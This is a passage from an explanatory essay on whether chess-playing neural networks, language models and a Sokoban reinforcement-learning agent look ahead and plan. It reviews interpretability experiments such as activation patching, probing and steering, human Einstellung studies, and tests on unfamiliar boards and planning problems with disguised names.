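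Longer searches add much more to playing strength. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that one network's rating rose from 1,658 to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase in searches added only 137 points. Badanin (2026) reports in *CHSM8* that, as of October 2026, search programs were still far stronger than any network playing without one.

Accuracy also falls as the solution gets longer. Miłosz and colleagues gave the Chessformer network thousands of positions with a forced mate and required it to choose correctly on each of its turns, using one forward pass per turn. It solved 99.9 per cent of the mates that took one ply, 98.8 per cent at three plies, 92.6 at five, 77.2 at seven and 58.0 at nine.

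One would expect this decline if the network looked ahead but could not look very far. One would also expect it of a recogniser, because long combinations vary more than short ones, so any particular long one comes up less often in training. Neither the network's strength nor its errors show how it chooses a move.

### Paying for the search in advance

Ruoss and colleagues use amortised planning, in which Stockfish does the computationally heavy search once and the network uses the results in every later game. In terms of the earlier formula for limited search, they train the quick estimate v(s) to match V(s, d), the estimate after a search of d plies, as closely as possible.

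Leela's networks learn from search in a slightly different way. During training games, a search program divides its effort among the legal moves, and the network learns to predict each move's share. DeepMind's network instead learns to predict the score Stockfish's search gave each move.

In both cases, training rewards the network for matching the search's results, however it arrives at them. The network might recognise features that usually go with a good move, store whole combinations such as a knight sacrifice followed by a rook check, or work through part of the line while it processes the position. Each layer can build on the results of the one before, so a network with 15 layers can carry out a short sequence of steps, though it cannot keep searching for as long as a position requires. Playing "without search" therefore means only that the code around the network does not run a search,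 and the network may still look ahead internally.

Ruoss and colleagues found a hint that a sequence of steps matters when they compared networks with the same number of parameters but different numbers of layers. The two-layer network solved 54.7 per cent of the puzzles and the 16-layer network solved 81.3 per cent, while 32 layers brought no further gain. But four layers did worse than two, and extra layers also help with many tasks that involve no search.

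Impressive moves are no better as evidence of looking ahead. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) tested an earlier Chessformer network on a famous game in which the grandmaster Nigel Short marched the white king up the board. The network chose the right king move at each of four turns, and they present this as a sign of long-term planning. But it chose each move in a separate forward pass, so it could have rated each one highly without representing where the king was going.

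### Finding a future move inside the network

Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of future moves inside an older Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, much as a language model treats a word. After every layer, it has a separate list of 768 numbers for each square. Each layer has 24 components called attention heads, which copy information from one square to another. To score a move, the network uses only the final numbers for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

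Jenner and colleagues used this last detail to decide where to look. If the network scores its next move from the squares involved, it might also store information about a later move on that move's squares. In the knight puzzle from the first section, the rook gives checkmate on h4 after the knight sacrifice on g6. If the network looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

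The researchers started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and kept those that seemed most likely to require look-ahead. They removed any puzzle in which a network much smaller than Leela, with 390,000 parameters, gave one of the player's correct moves more than a 10 per cent probability. They also removed puzzles in which Leela gave any of these moves less than 50 per cent. The small network had to give the opponent's best reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5 per cent, remained.

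Their main method, activation patching, is a form of intervention that shows which parts of a network hold the information behind a choice. It works as follows:

1. Run the network on the original position and note the probability of the correct move.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position in which that move no longer works, and save the internal numbers.
3. Run it on the original position again, but at one square in one layer, replace the numbers with those saved from the altered position. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
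4. Check how far the probability of the correct move has fallen.

A large fall means that the chosen square, at that layer, held information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions. The method depends on choosing a good altered position. If White's knight disappeared from the board, even a crude rule of thumb would give a different result, so patching would reveal little about look-ahead.

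This is why Jenner and colleagues used the small network to select the alterations, as the first section described. From a few hundred candidates for a typical position, they chose the one that affected the small network least while still ruining the correct move for Leela. Patching should then isolate what Leela computes and the small network does not.

Jenner and colleagues measured the effects of patching in log odds, which express a probability p as ln(p / (1 − p)). When they patched the square where the player's piece would land on the third ply, at layer 10, the log odds of the correct move fell by 1.88 on average. A fall of that size would lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent, or one of 90 per cent to 58 per cent.

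By comparison, the other square with the largest effect produced an average fall of 0.55, enough to reduce 50 per cent to 37 per cent. This comparison leaves out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, because both matter a great deal. It is otherwise demanding, since Jenner and colleagues used the largest effect among 61 squares in each puzzle.

In the knight puzzle, the square where patching mattered most also changed across the layers. In the early layers it was h6, where the two positions differed. In the middle layers it was h4, where the rook would land, and in the late layers it was g6, where the knight was about to go. Information about whether the rook's check would work seems to have reached h4 first and then influenced the knight move.

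Patching the square of the opponent's reply, the second ply, had a much smaller effect, even in puzzles where it differed from the square of the first move. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to need much computation, or that removing it would not make the first move look any worse. Either explanation is possible, but a complete line of play should include the reply, so the patching results don't show that the network computes one.

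### From the rook's square back to the knight's

The second set of experiments examined how this information moves between squares. One attention head in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. It often carried information from the square of the third ply to the square of the first, such as from h4 to g6 in the knight puzzle. Jenner and colleagues describe this as moving information backward in time, from a later move to an earlier one.

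They then blocked this single connection, one of about 1.5 million between squares in the network. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent or less. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, however, blocking the one connection lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network probably has other ways to pass this information back.

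Other heads seem to compute what a piece could do after a future move. Their connections follow the moves of one type of piece, so a "rook head" links squares a rook could travel between. Jenner and colleagues found 78 such heads for knights, bishops and rooks, and Monroe and Chalmers report that most heads in their network were of this type.

Jenner and colleagues picked out the heads that matched the piece due to arrive on the third-ply square, and blocked the information those heads carried away from that square. In 60 per cent of the puzzles whose lines continued beyond the third ply, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5. Blocking heads for other pieces had little effect. In the knight puzzle, this would be like blocking the information that a rook on h4 attacks the king.

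Stored combinations explain this result less well than they explain the patching results. If the network had learned only that a rook move to h4 often follows a knight sacrifice, there would be no obvious reason for it to compute what the rook would attack from there. The network seems to apply what it has learned about how pieces move in general to a piece that has not yet reached its square.

For the third finding, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe to predict the landing square of the third ply from the network's internal activity in the current position. On puzzles it had not seen in training, the probe's accuracy peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random parameters. That is still better than guessing among 64 squares, which would be right less than 2 per cent of the time, so even the raw position contains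 some clues.

The comparison with the untrained network shows that the probe did not solve the puzzles by itself. But it is a weak test of look-ahead, because any trained chess network contains useful information about attacks, pins and exposed kings. A probe might combine these into a good guess about the third ply. A stricter comparison would use a trained network that plays reasonably well but fails these puzzles. The probe result is more convincing alongside the interventions, which show that the network uses information from the same squares.

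### Did the choice of puzzles decide the result?

All these experiments used puzzles that Leela solved. Jenner and colleagues had a good reason for this, since a network that gets a puzzle wrong may not represent the correct line at all. But the results therefore provide little evidence about how often the network looks ahead, or whether it does so when it fails.

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) repeated the three tests on 8,648 puzzles that the same network got wrong even though one of its earlier layers had favoured the correct move. They found the same patterns, with somewhat smaller effects from the interventions. The evidence for look-ahead is therefore not just a result of choosing puzzles the network solved. These puzzles were still selected, though, because the network had to be able to find the rest of the solution after the first moves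 were played for it.

The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move in 83 per cent of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, compared with 47 per cent in the original collection. This was usually because the reply captured the piece. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the two squares differed. A typical chess position contains neither a sacrifice nor a single winning move, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that Leela looks ahead in every position.

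Skill at puzzles also may not reflect skill at chess more generally. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of the Chessformer network on puzzles alone. Its accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by about 260 rating points. Look-ahead that matters in puzzles may therefore contribute much less to an ordinary game.

Some evidence from complete games points the other way. Sandmann and colleagues had the network play the move it favoured after a given layer, with the contribution of later layers removed. Its rating rose slowly from 993 after layer 5 to 1117 after layer 11, then jumped to 1356 after layer 12, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. The jump starts at the layer where the important attention head passes information back from the third ply. This may be a coincidence, because the late layers also prepare the network's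 output in other ways, and information the network already has may not be readable until then.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz extended the tests to longer lines in the same network and concluded that it can process information up to seven moves ahead. These moves are plies, counting the move the network is about to choose as the first, so the seventh is the player's own fourth move. The evidence weakens with distance. Patching the square of the fifth ply affected the network's choice in most types of puzzle. A probe for the seventh ply was rarely right, though it was right more often than on an untrained network.

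The results depended heavily on the type of position. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves landed on the same square. The effects were strongest when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the player then moved somewhere else, as in the knight puzzle. They were weakest when the player's later move captured a piece the opponent had just moved. The attention head in layer 12 mattered mainly in the first case, and more when the line ended in checkmate. A different head was more active in lines without checkmate.

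A general search procedure should work much the same whichever squares coincide, so this looks more like a set of specialised routines. But the routines do not seem tied to a particular depth. Cruz found similar effects whether the sacrifice and the follow-up came at plies one to three, three to five or five to seven. The network appears to have learned something about sacrifices that it can apply at several points in a line, which makes it more flexible than a recogniser with a separate rule for each combination. Cruz accepts that the experiments cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

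Considering a single line, however long, would count as look-ahead but not as search. Cruz also tested whether the network considers more than one line, using 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good and Leela gave each a probability of around a half. If the network considers both lines, disrupting the later part of one should make it more likely to choose the other. When Cruz patched the third-ply square of one line, the first move of the other line often became more likely.

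This is the best evidence that the network goes beyond a single line, but the network could produce it without an elaborate comparison of lines. The probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 100 per cent, so anything that lowers one move's probability automatically raises the others. The network could look ahead separately from each candidate move, score each one, and turn the scores into probabilities in the final step. That would be a simple form of search in which the lines affect each other only at the end. It would lack a search program's powerful ability to drop a failed line and spend the time on another.

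A study of the stronger Chessformer network is consistent with this. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) broke the network's activity down into thousands of features, each of which responds to something fairly specific, such as a square that an enemy rook defends. They switched features off one at a time and recorded which ones affected a given move. They then compared the 100 features that most influenced each of the two most likely moves in a position. On average, the two sets shared only 7 per cent of their combined features, and less than 2 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move.

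The two sets of features also had little influence on each other. In positions where the network was confident, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67 per cent on average, and those for the rival move by 1.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning. It may mean that the network assesses candidate moves side by side, but a recogniser with separate patterns for each move would also produce separate sets of features. The network's design also makes this separation more likely, because it scores each move from the squares where the move starts and ends.

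Lin and colleagues also examined the knight puzzle, using a different network and method, and their results agree with the earlier ones. While the network was choosing the knight move, features for a rook attack were active at h4 and passed information to g6. Other features at g6 represented the black pawn's defense of that square. The network therefore at least partly represented the opponent's reply, which had left little trace in the patching experiments.

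It remains unclear how reliably the network evaluates the lines it represents. In the altered positions, Leela switched to a different move when a small change on the board spoiled the continuation, as a planner should. But Jenner and colleagues had deliberately picked alterations that changed Leela's choice. Their results help explain how the network detects that a line has failed, but they don't show how often it plays the familiar move anyway.

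## What happens when familiar patterns mislead or are missing?

Recognition and search usually lead to the same move, so researchers learn more from positions where the two should give different results. In some, a familiar pattern suggests one move but a short search would find a better one. Others are so unusual that the player recognises very little in them. A player that relies only on recognition should do badly in both. A planner should do better because it can work out consequences from the rules, but it should still do somewhat worse than usual because it uses recognition to decide which lines to follow.

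### A familiar checkmate hides a shorter one

In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution keeps someone from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water in jugs. After five puzzles that needed the same long method, more than 80 per cent of people kept using that method on puzzles that also had a much shorter solution.

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, looked for the effect in 34 strong chess players. They used a position in which White can force mate in two ways, both starting with a queen check on e6 that drives the black king to h8. One is a smothered mate, a famous pattern that young players learn early. White sacrifices the queen on g8, Black's rook has to take it, blocking the king's escape, and a knight gives mate on f7. This takes nine plies. The other mate is less familiar but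 takes only five. The queen moves from e6 to h6, and Black cannot stop it from giving mate next to the king.

The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win and thought aloud. All of them noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who didn't find the shorter mate saw the position again with a black bishop on h5 instead of c6. From h5 the bishop guards f7, which rules out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. All of these players then found the shorter mate, so they had been capable of finding it in the original position.

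To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues gave this second version to 24 weaker players. The table compares their success with that of the strong players on the original version.

| Strong players (average rating) | Found the short mate when both were possible | Weaker players (average rating) | Found the short mate when it was the only one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters (2554) | 100% | – | – |
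| International masters (2443) | 50% | Class A (1895) | 63% |
| Masters (2305) | 18% | Class B (1677) | 13% |
| Candidate masters (2129) | 0% | Class C (1506) | 0% |

Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution reduced strong players to the level of players about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points, below them. In normal games, a player rated 600 points lower than an opponent is expected to score only about 3 per cent of the available points. The estimate is rough, because each weaker group had eight players and the candidate masters' success rate was zero, so they may have fallen further than the experiment could measure. But a second experiment, with four other positions and new strong players, gave similar results. With the familiar solutions present, grandmasters and international masters together found 92 per cent of the better solutions, masters 69 per cent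 and candidate masters 35 per cent. Class A, B and C players found 91, 66 and 47 per cent when the familiar solutions were removed.

The strongest players did not succeed by looking longer. In the first experiment, those who found the short mate typically spent 7 to 10 seconds looking beyond the smothered mate, and those who missed it spent 8 or 9. In the second, grandmasters and international masters saw the better solution immediately half the time, compared with 9 per cent for candidate masters, which suggests that they recognised more. They were also better at finding it on a second look. In the three positions where anyone saw it immediately, they later found it in 11 of the 12 cases where they had missed it at first, compared with 11 of 32 for candidate masters.

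The smothered mate also shows a limit of think-aloud protocols. A player who names all nine plies may be reciting them from memory, so a long spoken line does not always come from search.

### Looking for an alternative in the wrong place

Eye movements help explain why the players missed the short mate. *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), by the same researchers, reports that players who said they were looking for a better solution kept looking at features of the one they had already found. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) adds that these players, who were candidate masters, spent little time on the squares they needed for the short mate. A second group, who saw only the version without the smothered mate, divided their attention evenly at first, then concentrated on those squares shortly before announcing the answer.

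The familiar idea still slowed players down after it had stopped working. Players who had first seen the version with both mates took 78 seconds to find the short mate in the other version, compared with 37 seconds for players who had not.

The players searched for an alternative, but they looked mostly at the part of the board that mattered for the smothered mate. These results suggest that recognition can direct a search as well as supply its first move, although gaze is only indirect evidence of thought.

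The players would probably have noticed if the familiar idea had been bad. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) repeated the eye-movement study and added positions in which the familiar move was a blunder. According to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*, the study tested 17 experts and 17 novices. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the blunder, and both groups gradually turned their attention away from it. Someone who acted on the pattern alone would have played the blunder. The players seem to have examined where the familiar move led, and the Einstellung effect kept them from finding a better move only when the familiar one looked sound.

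Stored knowledge can also make a player reject the right move. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 specialists in one opening. The specialists knew that Black should push a pawn to g5 in a certain position, and that the push is wrong if White's bishop stands on e2 instead of d3. The researchers then showed them a position with the bishop on e2 but a white knight on b3 instead of d4, which makes the push right again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, but none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned the push but rejected it as bad, applying the exception they had learned to a position where it no longer held.

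### A network that finds the winning move and drops it

A chess network can make a similar mistake. Sandmann and colleagues retested Leela's network for look-ahead on 8,648 of what they call forgotten puzzles, in which an earlier layer favours the winning move but the final output does not. The same selection rules gave 23,601 puzzles that the network solved.

The signs of look-ahead were only somewhat weaker in the forgotten puzzles. A probe for the third ply was right up to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent in the solved puzzles. In one puzzle with a mate in three plies, the network gave the winning move a probability of 5.8 per cent, and blocking the single connection from the third ply back to the first reduced it to 1.0 per cent. Look-ahead therefore supported the right move, but too weakly for the network to choose it.

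The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 per cent of them the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers preferred safe play. To test this, they measured how much each layer favours moves that change a particular feature of the position, such as the safety of the player's own king:

Δc = Σ π(m) × [c(s_m) − c(s)]

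π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, c(s) is the feature's score in the current position, and c(s_m) is its score after the move. If a layer gives 80 per cent to a move that improves king safety by 0.1 pawns and 20 per cent to a move that worsens it by 0.3, the result is 0.08 − 0.06, or 0.02, so the layer slightly favours safety. The early and middle layers favoured attacking features, while the later ones increasingly favoured king safety and fewer threats from the opponent.

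Sandmann and colleagues then changed the network's internal activity to weaken these preferences, a method called steering. The most effective version, applied just before the final layer, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. It recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Pushing the activity in random directions helped much less.

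This is good evidence that caution contributes to the errors, but the intervention did more than restore discarded answers. With it, the network also solved 34 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The intervention seems to have made the network favour bold moves in general, which puzzles usually reward. Sandmann and colleagues describe the preference for safety as a primary cause and do not claim to know how the network implements it.

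Sandmann and colleagues tested whether the network favoured safe moves because the search program it learned to imitate favoured them too. They ran the same kind of search on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it devoted 93.1 per cent of its effort to the winning move. The network would therefore have learned to play the solution if these positions had come up in training. In 77.5 per cent of them, the output of the second-to-last layer was closer to the search's result than the final output was.

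The last layer still makes the network much stronger in ordinary games. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that a preference for safety is sensible in most training positions and carries over to the rare ones where it is wrong.

The behaviour of Leela's network partly resembles the Einstellung effect. In both cases, a preference that usually works keeps the player or network from choosing a better move that it is able to find, and it chooses that move when researchers remove or weaken the preference. But the candidate masters did not find the short mate while the smothered mate was possible, whereas the network favoured the winning move partway through its computation and then dropped it. The players' familiar solution also still won the game, and their preference was for one specific pattern, while the network's was a general caution. The opening specialists who considered the right pawn push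 and rejected it are a closer human parallel.

Even a very short search would have corrected most of the network's errors. Besides choosing moves, the network can estimate the chance of winning from a position. Sandmann and colleagues had it evaluate the positions after the winning move and after the move it had chosen. In 97 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, it estimated a better chance of winning after the winning move.

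### Positions with few familiar patterns

Scrambling the pieces removes much of what a player could recognise. In 1982, Holding and Robert Reynolds tested players ranging from novices to experts on random positions. Gobet and Simon report that the stronger players recalled no more pieces than the weaker ones but searched more effectively for the best move.

Their advantage could still have depended on smaller patterns, since even a random position may contain an exposed king or two pieces that a knight can attack at once. The result shows that skill remains without whole-board patterns, but not how much of that skill is search.

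Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran similar tests on a neural network in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network about the size of DeepMind's to choose Stockfish's preferred move. They removed training positions with sets of pieces that only pawn promotion can produce, such as three white queens, and later tested the network on such positions. The network could choose illegal moves, so its errors also show how well it had learned the rules.

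The system made legal moves in all of the 1,000 ordinary puzzles and in 99.6 per cent of the 1,000 puzzles with unusual sets of pieces. It completely solved 58.8 per cent of the ordinary puzzles and 54.7 per cent of the unusual ones. All four illegal moves involved a pinned piece, which cannot move because that would expose the king to check. The system chose legal moves in the other 338 unusual puzzles that contained a pin.

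The network did worse on stranger boards. On boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, it still chose a legal move 90 per cent of the time, but it matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 per cent of the time. Several moves may win equally well on such a board, so matching the first choice is a harsh measure, but the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 14 per cent of the time.

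Complete games give a better idea of its strength. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rows start in a random order, so memorised openings help little. On Lichess, the network was rated 1571 in Chess960 and 1550 in standard chess. Against deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it did much worse in Chess960, finishing between levels 0 and 1, compared with between levels 2 and 3 in standard chess.

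Mészáros and colleagues suggest that the opponents explain this difference. People can't rely on memorised openings in Chess960 either, so a network with the same problem can keep its rating against them. But Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. A rating earned against people can therefore fail to show how much a network depends on familiar positions.

The network won 76 of 250 games as Black in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every White piece. It still finished last against a version of Stockfish adapted for variants. The network had never seen Black's goal in training, but capturing undefended pieces is a good habit in standard chess too, so some of its success may come from a familiar pattern that happens to fit.

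### Language models on strange boards

General language models have more trouble with unfamiliar chess positions. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tests them on three sets of 500 positions. The first set contains familiar positions, each of which appears at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The researchers made the second, less familiar set by playing 20 random plies from the start of a game, and the third, scrambled set by placing both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares.

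The table shows the average loss per move in pawns, compared with Stockfish's best move. An illegal move counts as a loss of ten pawns, the maximum. Some of the GPT-5 figures are calculated from the averages and percentage changes that Pleiss and colleagues report.

| Model | Familiar | Less familiar | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 0.14 | 2.07 | 7.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended reasoning | 0.35 | 4.34 | 8.30 |
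| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 0.12 | 0.7 | 2.99 |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the pattern of results matters more than the individual scores. Illegal moves cause most of the loss in performance on scrambled boards. Gemini made illegal moves 0.2 per cent of the time in familiar positions and 51.6 per cent of the time in scrambled ones, while Claude's rate rose from 2.2 to 72 per cent. Pleiss and colleagues regard this as their best evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position.

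The test measures more than planning, though. The models received each position as a line of text and had to work out where the pieces stood before choosing a move. Nearly half of the Claude answers counted as illegal were not properly written moves, although the general pattern also held with a different notation. The scrambled positions may also be harder in themselves. Leela, with two seconds of search per move, lost between 0.04 and 0.54 pawns on average, depending on the type of position.

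Pleiss and colleagues also argue that written reasoning mainly helps models use what they have memorised, because it reduced GPT-5's loss by 77 per cent in familiar positions and 65 per cent in scrambled ones. However, the absolute reduction was larger in scrambled positions, at about 5.5 pawns per move compared with 0.4 in familiar ones. One would expect this if the reasoning replaced missing recognition with search, or if it simply helped the model read the board. Pleiss and colleagues prefer the relative measure because the models had much more room to improve in scrambled positions.

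### Planning problems with the names disguised

Researchers can also remove familiar cues without making a problem harder. Planning researchers describe a task by listing its objects, the available actions, and each action's conditions and effects. In Blocksworld, for example, the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks. A model can predict from the name "pick up" that "holding" comes next, much as a chess player recognises a pattern. Replacing every name with a random string removes this cue but leaves the solution unchanged, so an ordinary planning program solves exactly as many tasks as before.

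In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models without tools on 360 new tasks from eight domains. They later added models released in 2026. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

| Model or program | Ordinary names | Random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
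| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 | 0% |

Models that were better at the task depended less on meaningful names. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as the program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning than it did with ordinary names, as you would expect if it had to work out what it could otherwise have guessed from the names.

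Disguising the names in a problem does not always stop a model from recognising it. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, including Blocksworld and Sokoban. It might then have used methods it had learned in training. But this can't explain most of its success, because disguising the names made it solve seven fewer tasks in the domains it recognised and seven fewer in the others, where it had solved more to begin with.

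*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that changed the names in stages. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, attempted the same 40 Blocksworld problems each time. It solved 67.5 per cent with the original names, 47.5 per cent with half of them replaced and 40 per cent with all of them replaced. The shortest solutions stayed the same length, so the change in wording probably caused the drop.

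The names used in a planning problem can mislead a language model, much as a familiar smothered mate can mislead a chess player. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained one language model to invent names that would make another fail. The invented names cut planning success by more than 70 per cent in some cases.

### What a wrong move can show

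A wrong move does not prove that a player or network failed to look ahead. Bush and colleagues require a planner to form plans, evaluate them and act on them, and any of these steps can fail. The candidate masters did not form the plan for the short mate. The opening specialists thought of the right plan but misjudged it. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela's network represented the winning line, which made the winning move more likely, but other preferences led it to choose a different move. Someone who saw only the moves could not tell these failures apart.

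Solving an unfamiliar problem does not prove that a model searched either, because some learned methods work almost everywhere. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from scratch. This works for any starting arrangement, whatever the blocks and actions are called, and requires little comparison of alternatives. The models' longest solutions ran to hundreds of steps, and GPT-5 produced one of 1,729 steps for a task about moving passengers by lift. A plan that long may come from repeating a simple routine with very little search.

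## Can an agent trained by trial and error form plans and act on them?

Leela's network learned to imitate a search program, which makes it hard to separate what the network computes from what the program computed during training. An agent that learns only from reward has no planner to imitate, so if it plans, it learned to do so because planning helped it earn reward.

Researchers have studied this question mainly in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban has no opponent, so a plan is a single sequence of actions with no replies to consider.

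### An agent that does better when it waits

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural-network agent on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes and four targets. The agent earned ten points for finishing a level and one for each box it put on a target, and lost a little for every step. It had no search program or built-in model of the game, and it solved 99 per cent of new levels. An older agent that had such a model solved 84 per cent in the same set-up.

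The network has three layers, which it runs three times before each action. Each layer stores a separate set of numbers for each square of the board, and the agent carries this memory from one action to the next. It can therefore keep working on a problem for several steps, unlike Leela's network.

Guez and colleagues tested whether the agent used this ability by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. Nothing on the board changed, but the network kept computing. The agent's performance improved by about 5 per cent on levels of medium difficulty. A simpler network, whose memory was not laid out like the board, did not improve.

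Extra time should help a planner, but it might also help a system that only recognises patterns. The agent's memory is empty at the start of a level, and its network passes detailed information mainly between neighbouring squares, so it might need several steps just to take in a pattern that covers the whole board. Human blitz games are ambiguous in the same way, since players who do worse with less time might lack time to plan or time to recognise patterns.

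Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. If a network imitated a planner almost perfectly, they saw no reason to deny that it was planning merely because of its inner workings. Their agent does well by that standard, but the standard cannot distinguish a planner from a very good recogniser.

### Reading a route from the agent's memory

Bush and colleagues trained a similar agent and looked for plans in its memory. They guessed that it would store them square by square, and trained probes to predict two things about each square:

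- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does;
- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does.

Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Because the right answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues measured success with an F1 score averaged over the possible answers. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The second layer's probes scored about 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent. Probes given only the contents of the square scored about 0.25 for boxes and 0.23 for the agent.

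That comparison favors the agent, because nobody could predict a box's route from one square of the board. When Bush and colleagues gave the comparison probes a block of nine squares, their scores roughly doubled, to about 0.52 and 0.46. Those scores were still far below the ones from a single square of the agent's memory.

When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. This meets the first condition for planning, that the agent forms sequences of possible future actions. Bush and colleagues also trained probes to predict each of the agent's next ten actions, but these did only slightly better than probes that read the board. The agent therefore seems to store its plan as a route across the board rather than as a timed list of actions.

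In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found similar routes in their own copy of the agent on much harder levels. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box moves 50 steps before they happened.

### What the agent does with extra time

Bush and colleagues held the agent in place for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra internal steps, and read the routes after each internal step. Averaged over 1,000 levels, the routes became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

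They also built levels in which the need for extra time should depend on distance. In each level, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target is tempting but blocks the corridor, so the agent has to push that box out of the way first.

The agent needed zero, one, two and three steps of waiting to solve at least half the levels with corridors 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares long, respectively. These numbers alone do not show that the agent was planning, because information simply spreading along a corridor would also take longer to cover a greater distance. The decoded routes are better evidence. In the longest corridors, the route grew backwards from the far end, and the agent's planned first push changed when the route reached the entrance.

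The agent also creates time to think when the experimenters provide none. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a small circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The agent's plans were worse than usual when it started circling, with an F1 score of 51 per cent against 68 per cent at the same point in other levels, and they improved faster while it circled.

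Two further tests suggest that most of the circling is not an accident. Making the agent wait six steps removed about 75 per cent of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, these agents often stood still instead of circling, and the total number of steps they spent circling or standing still stayed about the same. But the decision to take more time could itself rest on pattern recognition, as it could when chess players think longer over some moves.

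The extra time mainly keeps the agent from pushing boxes too soon. In levels that it solved only after waiting for six steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't wait.

### Making the agent take the longer route

To test the third condition, that plans influence actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route to the same goal. In one set the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

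A probe learns a direction in the network's activity for each of its possible outputs. Bush and colleagues added the direction for "never" to the agent's memory of the squares on the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long route. They counted this as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with random directions of similar size. The table shows the success rates in 200 levels of each kind.

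| Layer changed | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

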